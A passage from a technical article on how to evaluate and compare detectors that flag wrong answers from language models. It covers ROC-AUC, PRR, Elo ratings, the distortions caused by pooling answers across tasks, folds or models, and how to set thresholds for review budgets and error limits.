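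Vashurin and colleagues describe their combined scores as "the best across all tasks and models", which is true of their means for question answering, translation and summarization, but not of every dataset. On MMLU, whole-answer probability alone beat every combined score by 0.008 to 0.031 for all three language models and both ways of generating answers. The LM-Polygraph study suggests that comparing samples adds little here because multiple-choice answers are short and come from a fixed list.

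### When agreement points the wrong way

A detector can have a mean ROC-AUC above 0.5 and still fall below 0.5 on one task, where it tends to rate wrong answers as less uncertain than correct ones. Ghinassi and colleagues sampled six answers to each UNO-Bench question from two models, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Their self-consistency score is the share of the six that agree with the most common answer. They also tested answer spread, which is the average distance of the six answers from their centre in a space where answers with similar meanings are close together.

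| Model and detector | Audio | Audio and vision, multiple choice | Audio and vision, open answers | Vision | Task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, self-consistency | 0.451 | 0.563 | 0.633 | 0.723 | 0.593 |
| Gemini, answer spread | 0.665 | 0.543 | 0.589 | 0.617 | 0.604 |
| MiniCPM, self-consistency | 0.724 | 0.546 | 0.678 | 0.676 | 0.656 |
| MiniCPM, answer spread | 0.712 | 0.498 | 0.500 | 0.596 | 0.576 |

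On audio, Gemini's wrong answers tended to have more agreement than its right ones, even though the average of 0.593 might suggest that self-consistency is a weak but usable detector for Gemini. Rejecting the audio answers with the least agreement would probably have done slightly worse than rejecting at random. For MiniCPM, self-consistency worked best on audio.

Sampling error probably doesn't explain why Gemini's ROC-AUC of 0.451 is below 0.5. With 1,000 answers, the standard error of a ROC-AUC near 0.5 is about 0.018 if half the answers are wrong and 0.023 if a fifth are, so 0.451 is at least two standard errors below 0.5. The difference of 0.27 between the two models is far too large to be due to chance.

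The detector with the highest average for Gemini, 0.610, was another of Ghinassi and colleagues' own. It is based on how closely each reasoning step matches the sound or picture in the question, and its ROC-AUC on audio was only 0.482. Someone who picked it for an audio application because of its average would have got a detector no better than chance, although answer spread reached 0.665 on the same task. The two detectors weren't tested on exactly the same answers, because they broke ties between equally common answers differently, and ties occurred on 28.9% of Gemini's questions. Ghinassi and colleagues advise checking any such detector on a small labelled sample from each kind of input before relying on it.

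### Ranks and wins

One way to stop a task like GSM8K from dominating the average is to rank the detectors on each task and average the ranks. Differences between tasks in units and in the size of the possible gain then no longer affect the result.

Ielanskyi and colleagues describe the LM-Polygraph summary as an average of ranks. In the benchmark's figures, Vashurin and colleagues label the numbers "Mean PRR" but add "the lower the better", which fits ranks better than PRR. Mean rank can put two methods in the opposite order from mean PRR.

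A weakness of mean rank is that the order of two detectors can depend on which other detectors are in the table. If we compare only whole-answer probability and perplexity on Falcon's four question-answering tasks, whole-answer probability does better on two, ties on one and does worse on GSM8K. Its mean rank is 1.375, against 1.625 for perplexity. If we rank all 12 scores in the study, perplexity comes out ahead, with a mean rank of 4.75 against 6.375 for whole-answer probability. Whole-answer probability falls to 12th on GSM8K because the ten other scores also do better than it there.

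Near-duplicate scores make this worse. Ghinassi and colleagues' five scores based on reasoning correlate with each other at 0.91 on average with Gemini and 0.94 with MiniCPM. Another score that ranks below one of them will often rank below all five, and so drop five places even though the five are almost the same score.

A win rate is the share of tasks on which one detector beats another. It doesn't depend on the other detectors in the table, but it ignores the size of each win or loss. With ties counting half, whole-answer probability has a win rate of 62.5% against perplexity, though its two wins are by 0.016 and 0.024 and its loss is by 1.175. Win rates can also fail to give a consistent ranking. If three detectors rank A-B-C, C-A-B and B-C-A on three tasks, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three tasks.

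### Elo ratings

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose summarizing the results with Elo ratings, which come from chess. They treat each combination of dataset and language model as a game between two detectors, which the one with the better score wins. They draw games at random and adjust the ratings after each one until they settle. The ratings then imply that detector A beats detector B with probability

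1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and the win rate of 62.5% to a lead of 89 points if only those two detectors play.

Elo's main advantage is that it can compare detectors that different researchers tested on partly different tasks, as long as the detectors have opponents in common. Ielanskyi and colleagues also calculated separate ratings for question answering, code, and writing under fixed rules. Different detectors did well on each, which an overall rating would have hidden, just as a mean does. The researchers concluded that no single method suits every task.

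If every detector has a result on every task and all pairs are compared equally often, Elo should put the detectors in the same order as mean rank, apart from random noise, because both then depend on each detector's total wins. Elo therefore has the same weakness as mean rank. With all 12 scores in the Falcon comparison, perplexity would have a higher rating than whole-answer probability. The Elo formula would then predict that perplexity is more likely to do better on any given task, although it was ahead on only one of the four.

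Elo also ignores the size of each win, and its ratings are relative, so one detector could rank first even if all of them were useless. Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore include random scores as a player. On models without instruction training, the random scores had a high rating, which shows that the real detectors did poorly there.

### Weighting by precision

We could also give more weight to tasks where we know the ROC-AUC more precisely. The usual weight, one divided by the squared standard error, is the best choice if the detector has the same true ROC-AUC on every task. That clearly doesn't hold for Gemini's self-consistency on audio and vision, so the weighted mean would mostly describe whichever task had the most data.

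Tasks with high scores can also get more weight. Suppose a detector has a ROC-AUC of 0.932 on one task and 0.70 on another, each with 100 right and 100 wrong answers. The standard errors are about 0.019 and 0.037, so the first task gets nearly four times the weight. The weighted mean is 0.88, compared with a plain mean of 0.82. A random-effects average reduces both problems by adding the variance between tasks to each squared standard error, but it needs more than a handful of tasks to estimate that variance.

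The safest option is to publish the full table along with the mean, the range and the number of tasks on which the detector did worse than random. For Falcon's whole-answer probability, the mean is 0.343, the range is −0.175 to 0.638, and one of the four tasks is below zero. Ielanskyi and colleagues object that readers can draw conflicting conclusions from large tables, depending on which results the writers highlight. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing their main summary before they see the results, but a single number doesn't resolve a conflict between tasks.

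### Many datasets, few independent tests

The *CoCoA* study used seven datasets, three language models and two ways of generating answers, which gives 42 results for each detector. The six results for each dataset use the same questions, so the 42 results are not independent tests. Any bias in AlignScore also affects three of the seven datasets, so averaging over them doesn't remove it.

If n results have the same variance and each pair has correlation r, their mean is as precise as the mean of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent results. With a correlation of 0.5, twelve results give a mean as precise as that of about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more results with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.

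Counting wins has the same problem. Suppose a detector beats its rival in all 12 combinations of four datasets and three models. If the two detectors were equally good and the 12 results were independent, the chance that either one would win all 12 would be 0.0005. If the same detector always wins with all three models on a dataset, there are only four independent results, and the chance is 0.125.

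Repeating a test on the same questions doesn't show whether a difference would hold on other questions. Ghinassi and colleagues compared their combined detector with self-consistency over 100 randomised runs. On the open answers from MiniCPM, the combined detector's ROC-AUC was 0.008 lower, with a p-value below 0.001. The random choices in the procedure therefore don't explain the difference, but there were only 200 test questions. Even if half the answers were wrong and the two ROC-AUCs had a correlation of 0.95, the standard error from the choice of questions would be about 0.012, which is larger than the difference. For this reason, Ghinassi and colleagues also report separate tests that resample the questions.

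To judge whether a result will carry over to a new task, we have to treat the tasks as the sample. In the *CoCoA* results for the most probable sample, perplexity's PRR@50 is on average 0.19 higher than whole-answer probability's across the 12 combinations of three models and four question-answering datasets. Treating the 12 differences as independent gives a standard error of 0.12. If we first average over the three models within each dataset and use the four resulting differences, the standard error rises to 0.21. Even that is only a rough guide, because three of the four differences are close to zero (−0.03, −0.02 and −0.01) and the other is 0.81.

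## What goes wrong when answers from several datasets are pooled?

Pooling means putting the answers from several tasks into one list and computing a single score. Much of that score depends on comparisons between unlike answers, such as a wrong answer about a picture and a right answer to a maths problem. A detector can therefore get a high pooled score by giving higher uncertainty to the harder tasks, even if it can't find the errors within any task. Conversely, a detector that is perfect within every task can have a pooled score worse than chance. Pooling is the right choice for a system that applies one threshold to mixed requests, as long as the pooled data has a similar mix of tasks to the requests the system receives.

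### Pairs within and between tasks

ROC-AUC is the share of wrong-right pairs that are in order, so we can group the pairs by the tasks that the two answers come from. Let W_s be the number of wrong answers in task s, R_t the number of right answers in task t, and W and R the totals over all tasks. Then

pooled A = sum over all s and t of (W_s × R_t) / (W × R) × A_st,

where A_st is the chance that a random wrong answer from task s has a higher uncertainty score than a random right answer from task t. If s and t are the same task, A_st is that task's own ROC-AUC. If they are different, it depends on how the scores in one task compare with the scores in the other.

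Suppose an easy task has 10 errors in 100 answers and a hard task has 70 errors in 100. A "task-only" score gives every hard answer an uncertainty of 0.7 and every easy answer 0.1. A "shifted" score ranks the answers perfectly within each task, but gives every easy answer a higher uncertainty than any hard answer.

| Wrong answer from | Right answer from | Pairs | Weight | Task-only score | Shifted score |
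|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | 900 | 9.4% | 0.50 | 1 |
| Hard | Hard | 2,100 | 21.9% | 0.50 | 1 |
| Hard | Easy | 6,300 | 65.6% | 1 | 0 |
| Easy | Hard | 300 | 3.1% | 0 | 1 |
| Pooled | Pooled | 9,600 | 100% | 0.81 | 0.34 |

The task-only score has a ROC-AUC of 0.50 on each task and 0.81 on the pooled answers. The shifted score has a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on each task and 0.34 on the pooled answers.

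In more than two thirds of the pairs here, the wrong and right answers come from different tasks. Pairs with the wrong answer from the hard task and the right one from the easy task are 21 times as common as the reverse, so an uncertainty score that is higher on the hard task gets a much higher ROC-AUC. The share of pairs within a task shrinks further as more tasks are added, and would be only 10% with ten tasks of equal size and equal error rate.

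### A benchmark where pooling changed the order

Ghinassi and colleagues tested ways to detect wrong answers to questions about sound and pictures, and calculated both pooled scores and task averages. Their test set has 2,984 questions, of which 800 are on audio, 1,184 are on vision, and 1,000 need both. Those 1,000 consist of 800 multiple-choice and 200 open questions. The table shows three scores for Gemini's answers. Semantic Volume measures how much space six sampled answers take up when a program places answers with similar meanings close together.

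| Uncertainty score | Task average | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Volume | 0.6017 | 0.6365 |
| Combined reasoning score | 0.6046 | 0.6081 |
| Match between reasoning steps and input | 0.6102 | 0.6123 |

Semantic Volume is clearly the best of the three when answers are pooled and the worst when results are averaged across tasks. Ghinassi and colleagues explain that its typical value differs between tasks and happens to be higher on harder ones. This is plausible, since open answers can vary more than the letter of a multiple-choice option, and Gemini gets most of the open questions wrong.

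We can check this explanation by estimating the weights. A detector that ranks answers almost at random has an AUARC (the average accuracy of the answers kept) close to the model's accuracy. We can therefore estimate the model's error rates from the AUARC of the weakest detector in the study, which prompts Gemini to choose one of five confidence levels. The estimates are about 17% on audio, 19% on vision, 36% on multiple-choice questions and 58% on open ones.

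With these error rates, only about 27% of the pairs compare two answers from the same task. Semantic Volume orders about 60% of those pairs correctly, compared with 62% for the combined reasoning score. To produce the pooled figures, Semantic Volume must order about 65% of the between-task pairs correctly, and the combined reasoning score about 60%. Semantic Volume's pooled lead therefore comes entirely from comparisons between tasks.

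By the same estimates, a score based only on which of the four tasks a question came from would have a pooled ROC-AUC of about 0.65, higher than any detector in the study achieved on Gemini's pooled answers.

For the other model, MiniCPM, pooling favoured self-probing, which uses stated confidence. Self-probing had a pooled ROC-AUC of 0.698, against 0.650 for the combined reasoning score, but the combined score was slightly ahead on the task average, by 0.660 to 0.656. Ghinassi and colleagues suggest that the model states higher confidence on tasks where it succeeds more often. They describe this as calibration between tasks, which pooled ROC-AUC rewards "as if it were discrimination".

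They still use pooled data for some tests that compare two detectors on the same questions, because they expect the part of each score that comes from differences between tasks to mostly cancel when they subtract one score from the other. But this works only if the two detectors rank the tasks similarly, and self-probing and the combined score apparently don't. In the pooled test, self-probing led by 0.039 (p = 0.003). This is good evidence that self-probing would lead again on new questions from the same mixture, but not that it is better at finding errors within a task.

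### One threshold for mixed requests

Ye and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice. They argue that, for models that call functions, it generally isn't practical to set a separate threshold for each kind of request. If so, a detector has to work on a mixture of requests. A model's accuracy on a mixture is the average of its accuracies on the parts, weighted by size, but ROC-AUC can't be calculated this way. Ye and colleagues therefore combine the tasks and test the detectors again.

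The table shows their results for four scores, averaged over eight language models. We calculated the means.

| Uncertainty score | Range on the four single tasks | Mean of the four | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.49–0.58 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.67–0.72 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Average surprise per token | 0.72–0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Total surprise (likelihood of the whole call) | 0.71–0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

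(Predictive entropy estimates how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers.)

Length does better on the combined tasks than on any single task, while average surprise does worse than on any single task. Total surprise does best on the combined tasks, so choosing it by its average across the single tasks would have been right. But average surprise is almost as good on the single tasks, and you couldn't tell from the averages that it would be 0.05 worse than total surprise on the combined tasks.

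The effect is clearest when Ye and colleagues combine just two tasks, each with 200 requests. In one, the model has to choose among several functions, and in the other it also has to make several calls. Length has ROC-AUCs of 0.58 and 0.55 on the separate tasks but 0.64 on the combination, while predictive entropy falls from 0.71 and 0.72 to 0.68. Because the tasks are of equal size, at least half of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer take the two answers from different tasks. Length must order roughly 70% of those pairs correctly, compared with about 65% for predictive entropy. Requests that need several calls have longer answers and are probably harder, so length helps to identify the harder task, even though it is little better than chance at finding the errors within either task.

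Ye and colleagues had to pool answers in one of their tests, which included requests that none of the available functions could satisfy. A correct refusal contains no call to score, so they kept only the requests where the model made a call anyway. All of those calls are wrong, so ROC-AUC is undefined for this task on its own. They therefore combined these calls with the answers to simple requests that the model could satisfy.

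Depending on the model, between 37 and 215 impossible requests remained. If a model also got 32 of 400 simple requests wrong, 54% to 87% of the wrong-right pairs would compare an impossible request with a simple one. These between-task pairs measure whether a detector can flag a call that the model should never have made, which is what Ye and colleagues want to know.

### When to pool

Averaging over tasks is better for finding out whether a score can detect errors among answers of the same kind, and for evaluating a system that sets a separate threshold for each task. Pooling is better for evaluating a system that has one threshold for all tasks, because that system has to compare answers from different tasks. If it can review only 100 of the 200 answers in our two-task example, reviewing all the hard ones catches 70 of the 80 errors. The task-only score is useful for that, although it can't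 detect errors within a task.

However, a pooled result is realistic only if the mixture of questions is. Suppose the easy task supplies 180 of the 200 questions instead of 100, with the same error rates and the same scores. The task-only score's pooled ROC-AUC falls from 0.81 to 0.70, and the shifted score's rises from 0.34 to 0.58, while each score's average over the tasks stays the same. Ye and colleagues' mixture has 400 simple requests and 200 of each other kind because the original benchmark had those numbers, and real users may send a quite different mix.

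Ye and colleagues' argument is also weaker when a system can tell the tasks apart. Before running any calls, a program can count the functions a request offers and the calls the model has written. It could use a different threshold for each combination, although it would need labelled examples of each to choose the thresholds.

Using a separate threshold for each task would completely fix the shifted score. Equivalently, subtracting a suitable constant from its scores on the easy task would raise its pooled ROC-AUC from 0.34 to 1.00. No such adjustment can help the task-only score find errors within a task, since it gives every answer in a task the same value. A low pooled ROC-AUC may therefore be easy to fix if the ROC-AUC within each task is high, but values near 0.50 within tasks are not easy to fix, even when the pooled ROC-AUC is high.

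Rescaling scores differently for each task, such as by calibrating a detector separately on each one, can change the pooled ROC-AUC even if it keeps the order within each task. Not every such rescaling is an improvement. If we replace each of the shifted score's values with its percentile within its own task, the pooled ROC-AUC rises only to 0.81, because 70% of the hard answers are wrong and many of them now have low percentiles. For example, a wrong hard answer at the 40th percentile ranks below a right easy answer at the 80th.

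I would report the task average, the pooled score, and the pooled score of a detector that scores each answer only by its task. If a detector doesn't beat that baseline, as seems to be the case for Gemini's pooled answers, a rule about which tasks to accept answers from might work just as well.

### PRR has the same problem

Pooling distorts the Prediction Rejection Ratio (PRR) in much the same way as it distorts ROC-AUC. The table shows both measures for the two-task example, with tied answers in random order.

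| Score and data | ROC-AUC | Replacement PRR | Full-range PRR | PRR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-only, each task | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task-only, pooled | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Shifted, each task | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shifted, pooled | 0.34 | −0.31 | −0.05 | −0.41 |

Replacement PRR is 2A − 1, so the same sum over pairs of tasks applies to it. The last two columns show retained-answer PRR, which we can't split into pairs because the penalty for an error depends on its rank in the whole list, and pooling changes that rank. Over the full range, an error that is the most confident of 100 answers adds 5.19 to the total penalty on its own task. If we pool those answers with 100 others that are all more confident, the error drops to rank 101 of 200 and adds only 0.69. If the others are all less confident, it stays at rank 1 and adds 5.88.

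The shifted score does so badly on PRR@50 because a system that uses it rejects all 100 easy answers first, and 90 of those are right. Accuracy on the answers it keeps falls from 60% to 30%. Full-range PRR also includes the later rejections, when the system rejects the 70 wrong hard answers and keeps the 30 right ones.

The task-only score also shows a weakness in the practical argument for stopping at 50%. At that rejection rate, a system using this score keeps all its answers to easy questions and rejects all its answers to hard ones. It is useless to someone who asks only hard questions, even though its overall coverage looks acceptable.

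Real results show a similar effect for AUARC, which ranks detectors in the same order as full-range PRR. On MiniCPM's answers, Ghinassi and colleagues' self-probing had nearly the same average AUARC as the combined reasoning score, 0.693 against 0.692. Pooling the answers widened the gap to 0.735 against 0.714.

Pooling does have one advantage for PRR, since using a single denominator avoids the problem of averaging ratios. If a company puts all its answers into one queue and rejects the most uncertain, pooled PRR is the share of the possible improvement that the detector achieves.

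This advantage disappears if the tasks use different quality measures. Suppose we pool trivia answers, which score 0 or 1, with translations that score between 0.8 and 0.9 on COMET. To get a perfect PRR, a detector would have to rank every translation between the right trivia answers and the wrong ones. The pooled PRR would therefore depend heavily on an arbitrary comparison between decent translations and right trivia answers.

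### Pooling across cross-validation folds

Pooling can affect results even on a single dataset. Researchers often test a trained detector with cross-validation. They divide the questions into, for example, five groups called folds, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until every fold has been the test set. They can then average the five ROC-AUCs or pool all the test scores and calculate a single ROC-AUC.

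Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) did both for 13 detectors on seven datasets in *From Tokens to Semantics*. With GPT-4.1-mini's answers, the same kind of detector was best on all but one dataset, a set of 30 questions about long documents.

| Detector | Mean of five folds | Pooled folds |
|---|---|---|
| Gated Hybrid | 0.731 | 0.688 |
| CoCoA, whole-answer version | 0.683 | 0.728 |

(On two other datasets, the winner changed between close variants of the same method, by about 0.001.)

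CoCoA combines an answer's token probabilities with how much the answer differs from other samples. It needs no training, so its scores have the same scale in every fold, and pooling them gives the ordinary ROC-AUC on all 30 questions. This is a better estimate than the mean of five ROC-AUCs from six questions each, because it also uses pairs of answers from different folds, which are about 80% of all pairs.

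The Gated Hybrid detector is different because it includes a trained classifier. Pooling compares scores from five versions of that classifier, each trained on at most 24 questions, and the same score may not mean the same thing in two versions. The fold mean avoids this problem, but no single column is fully fair to both detectors. This hardly matters here because the 95% intervals for the pooled scores overlap widely, running from 0.47 to 0.88 for Gated Hybrid and from 0.53 to 0.92 for CoCoA.

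Gated Hybrid also combines two scales within each fold. It uses a form of semantic entropy when the sampled answers differ in meaning, and the classifier's estimated probability of an error when they all have the same meaning. With ten samples, a nine-to-one split has an ordinary semantic entropy of 0.33. The detector would rank an answer with a classifier probability of 0.40 as more uncertain than this one, although 0.40 on one scale doesn't necessarily mean more uncertainty than 0.33 on the other.

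In an extreme case, pooling scores from different folds can give a useless detector an ROC-AUC of 0 instead of 0.5. Suppose 15 of 30 answers are wrong, and we test one answer at a time after training on the other 29. A classifier that predicts only the error rate in its training data gives 14/29 when the test answer is wrong and 15/29 when it is right. Every wrong answer therefore gets a lower uncertainty score than every right one, so the pooled ROC-AUC is 0. Pawar and colleagues largely avoid this effect by keeping the share of errors about equal across folds.

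### Pooling across language models

Tests often pool answers from several language models, which can have very different error rates. For example, Cherif calculated a ROC-AUC of 0.932 from four models' answers, but it fell to 0.778 on the one model that made errors.

Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, claims that pooling answers from six models cancelled out a useful signal. The models answered questions from retrieved passages. For each answer, a program linked sentences to passages with similar meanings, and a classifier used the pattern of links to predict whether the answer contained unsupported claims. Shen found that unsupported claims tended to have weaker links than supported ones in answers from three Llama-2 models, but stronger links in answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B.

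| Answers | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 models | 0.524 |
| GPT models and Mistral | 0.509 |
| All six models | 0.556 |
| All six, with the sign reversed for GPT and Mistral | 0.669 |

These numbers don't support the claim. If two opposite signals had cancelled, the pooled score would be closer to chance than the separate scores, but it is further from chance than either. The unweighted average of the six models' own ROC-AUCs is 0.46, so pooling raised the score.

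The increase to 0.669 isn't evidence of a hidden signal either. Reversing the sign for GPT and Mistral slightly lowers their combined ROC-AUC, from 0.509 to 0.491, so the improvement must come from pairs that compare a Llama answer with a GPT or Mistral answer. These pairs are easy to order because the Llama models make more errors.

The models' error rates range from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for the smallest Llama. From these rates, we estimate that a score based only on whether an answer came from a Llama model would have a pooled ROC-AUC of about 0.64. A score based only on which of the six models wrote the answer would have about 0.73. The reversed scores probably reach 0.669 mainly because the reversal separates Llama answers from the others.

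GPT-3.5's own ROC-AUC of 0.244 is some evidence of a real reversal. With about 11 errors among 141 answers, a chance-level score would have a standard error of about 0.09, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although GPT-3.5 is only one of six models. GPT-4's 0.456 is based on about six errors, too few to support much of a conclusion, and Mistral's 0.505 isn't a reversal. Shen is right to recommend separate results for each model, since pooling can add a false signal, although it didn't cancel a true one here.

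### Pooling across kinds of error

Even on one dataset with one model, ROC-AUC pools errors of different kinds. It compares every error with the same right answers, so the overall ROC-AUC is the average of the ROC-AUCs for each kind, weighted by that kind's share of the errors.

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) separates wrong answers that a model repeats when asked the same question three times from wrong answers that vary. Its uncertainty score measures how much the three answers disagree. Across four models and three datasets, the score had a ROC-AUC of 0.34 to 0.55 on repeated errors and 0.80 to 0.96 on varying ones.

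This gap is partly circular, because the score measures nearly the same agreement that defines the two groups. Darshan and colleagues therefore kept the groups fixed and measured how much the full responses differed in meaning. The gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.26, but varying errors were still easier to detect in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

The mixture of errors can reverse a comparison between models. The table shows the disagreement score for LLaDA and Dream, two models that write by filling in masked text over many steps. We calculated the last column from the others.

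| Dataset and model | Share of errors repeated | ROC-AUC, repeated errors | ROC-AUC, varying errors | ROC-AUC, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, LLaDA | 69.9% | 0.479 | 0.900 | 0.606 |
| HotpotQA, Dream | 28.5% | 0.340 | 0.796 | 0.666 |
| PopQA, LLaDA | 65.1% | 0.521 | 0.917 | 0.659 |
| PopQA, Dream | 16.4% | 0.443 | 0.795 | 0.737 |

On both datasets, disagreement detects each kind of error better for LLaDA than for Dream, but its overall ROC-AUC is higher for Dream. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The ranking reverses here because Dream repeats fewer of its errors, so more of them are the kind that disagreement can detect.

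Dream's higher overall figure correctly measures how well disagreement separates Dream's errors from its right answers. Unlike the pooled scores in the two-task example, it doesn't come from comparing dissimilar right answers. But disagreement can't be relied on to catch Dream's repeated errors, for which its ROC-AUC is below 0.5 on both datasets.

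## Which measure suits which decision?

The right measure depends on what limits the system. If people can review only a fixed share of the answers, we should compare detectors by the error rate among the answers that remain. If the system must stay below a maximum error rate, we should compare them by how many answers they let it keep. If we know what errors and rejections cost, we can compare the costs directly. ROC-AUC and PRR average over many thresholds, which suits research on detectors that have no particular use yet. ("PRR" means the retained-answer form unless the text says otherwise.)

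Detectors X and Y from the ten-answer example show how much the decision matters. X has a slightly higher ROC-AUC, but the answer it scores as most certain is wrong, while the four answers Y scores as most certain are all right.

| Decision | X | Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject 20% of answers | 12.5% of the rest wrong | 37.5% of the rest wrong | X |
| Reject 60% of answers | 25% of the rest wrong | 0% of the rest wrong | Y |
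| Allow at most 15% errors | Keeps 8 answers | Keeps 4 answers | X |
| Allow at most 10% errors | Keeps none | Keeps 4 answers | Y |
| An error costs 2, a rejection costs 1 | Total cost 4 | Total cost 6 | X |
| An error costs 10, a rejection costs 1 | Total cost 10 | Total cost 6 | Y |

(The last two rows use each detector's cheapest threshold.)

A detector that ranked answers by their true chance of being wrong would be the best choice in every row. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three kinds of decision have the same best rule, which is to keep the answers whose expected error is below a threshold and reject the rest. The three differ only in the threshold. Real detectors approximate the true ranking imperfectly and make their mistakes in different parts of it, so the choice of measure matters.

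### Comparing detectors in research

Researchers who publish a new detector seldom know who will use it or at what threshold. Traub and colleagues warn that results at a single threshold can then be misleading, and recommend a measure that covers all thresholds.

Every such measure still depends on an assumption about how people will use the detector. Franc and colleagues point out that AURC is the expected error rate of the kept answers if every coverage is equally likely. Full-range PRR is a rescaled AURC, so it also treats a system as equally likely to answer 1% or 99% of its questions.

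ROC-AUC is the better default for right-or-wrong labels on a fixed set of answers, because it has a settled rule for ties and one very confident error can't dominate it. PRR is needed for graded quality scores. In both cases, researchers should also publish each detector's curve of error rate against coverage, so that readers can see where the curves cross.

A measure that mixes ranking with accuracy can mislead when the models being compared differ in accuracy. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares three language models, with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters, on decisions in fields such as law and medicine. The excess AURC fell from 1.89% to 1.75% to 1.48% as the models grew. This does not by itself show that larger models rank their own errors better, as the paper concludes, because excess AURC also falls when a model makes fewer errors.

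To separate the two effects, we can subtract excess AURC from AURC, which leaves a perfect detector's AURC. That value depends only on the error rate. The implied error rates are about 17%, 16% and 14%, and the implied full-range PRRs are about 0.88, 0.88 and 0.89, so the ranking barely improved.

### A fixed budget for review

A team that can check 20% of the answers needs to know the error rate at 80% coverage. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends fixing the rejection rate when the cost of a rejection can't be specified precisely but the capacity to process rejected cases is limited.

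At a budget of 20%, detector Y is worse than random rejection, because both of the answers it rejects are right. At 60%, only Y removes every error. PRR@50 favours X and full-range PRR favours Y, but neither shows which detector is better at the team's own budget. If the budget varies from day to day, the team can average the error rate over the range it expects, such as 10% to 20%, instead of using a preset cut-off.

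The share of decisions a team can review can also determine whether a better model is worth paying for. When the least confident 20% of decisions were rejected, the three models in *Chinese Decision* were wrong on 7.5%, 6.8% and 5.3% of the rest. When half were rejected, all three were wrong on less than 0.7%. A team that can review half the decisions would gain very little from the largest model.

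A team that handles answers in batches can sort each batch by uncertainty and review exactly the top fifth. If answers arrive one at a time, the system needs a threshold set in advance, and the share it rejects will drift. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), a study of biomedical question answering, sets thresholds on training data to reach a target coverage, then reports accuracy alongside the coverage reached on test data. A fair comparison needs both figures, since a detector can look more accurate just because its threshold rejected more answers.

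### A maximum tolerated error rate

For a system with a limit on its error rate, the natural measure is the largest share of answers it can keep without exceeding that limit. A small change in the limit can reverse which detector ranks higher. Detector X keeps twice as many answers as Y at a 15% limit, but none at a 10% limit.

The threshold also has to work on new answers. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions). For each target error rate from 5% to 30%, the researchers chose the threshold that kept the most answers while meeting the target on about 150 calibration questions. They then applied it to about 150 test questions and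 measured the gap between the target and the error rate of the kept answers. The average gap is the target calibration error (TCE).

Two detectors with the same ROC-AUC can have very different TCEs. On TriviaQA answers from Gemma 3 4B, semantic entropy and a probe trained to predict correctness both had a ROC-AUC of 0.752. The TCE was 21.5 percentage points for semantic entropy and 7.4 for the probe.

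Ties probably explain much of this difference, because all answers with unanimous samples have a semantic entropy of zero. If 12% of those answers are wrong, the system can't meet a 5% error target without rejecting everything. ROC-AUC counts each tied pair of a right and a wrong answer as half correct, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

Phillips and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to combine each entropy-based score with the probe, which gives different scores to answers that tie on entropy. For Gemma on TriviaQA, adding the probe to semantic entropy cut the TCE to 5.7 percentage points. The table shows the TCE in percentage points, averaged over the four models. We calculated the averages for the scores that include the probe.

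| Score | TriviaQA, alone | TriviaQA, with probe | BioASQ, alone | BioASQ, with probe | MedicalQA, alone | MedicalQA, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average surprise per token | 18.9 | 6.2 | 27.8 | 15.8 | 55.3 | 52.8 |
| Semantic entropy | 8.4 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 15.6 | 41.1 | 49.4 |
| Probe that predicts semantic entropy | 8.3 | 6.3 | 18.9 | 17.9 | 55.1 | 49.8 |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that the combination generally helps. That is clearly true for average surprise, but not for semantic entropy, the best entropy-based score on BioASQ and MedicalQA. Adding the probe to semantic entropy raised the average TCE on both of those sets and lowered it on TriviaQA only because of Gemma. The BioASQ increase came almost entirely from Qwen3 4B, whose TCE rose from 19.7 to 38.9 points even though its ROC-AUC rose slightly, from 0.717 to 0.722.

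When no threshold meets the target, the system answers nothing, but TCE uses the model's overall error rate, as if the system had answered everything. This is almost certainly why six of the seven scores for Gemma on MedicalQA had the same TCE, 65.7 points. TCE also penalizes an error rate of 2% as much as one of 8% when the target is 5%, although only the second exceeds the target. Reporting coverage and the actual error rate side by side for each target would be more informative.

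The calibration sets were also small for such strict targets. Suppose a threshold keeps 60 calibration answers and 3 are wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. Choosing the threshold that keeps the most answers makes the observed rate even less reliable, because it favours thresholds whose error rate happened to be low on the calibration set. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, we would need 59 kept answers with no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, and 299 to be as confident that it is below 1%.

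### Known costs

Suppose a rejection costs 1, because somebody has to look up the answer, and an error costs 10. An answer with probability p of being wrong costs 10p on average if the system keeps it and 1 if it doesn't. Rejecting is cheaper if 10p is more than 1, so the system should reject any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. In general, it should reject an answer if

p > cost of a rejection / cost of an error.

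This is Chow's rule, which *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* traces to a paper from 1957.

The rule compares p with a fixed number, so the detector's probabilities have to be accurate as well as correctly ordered. Suppose 1,000 answers fall into three groups: 500 with 4% wrong, 300 with 20% wrong, and 200 with 60% wrong. The table applies the 10% threshold to three detectors.

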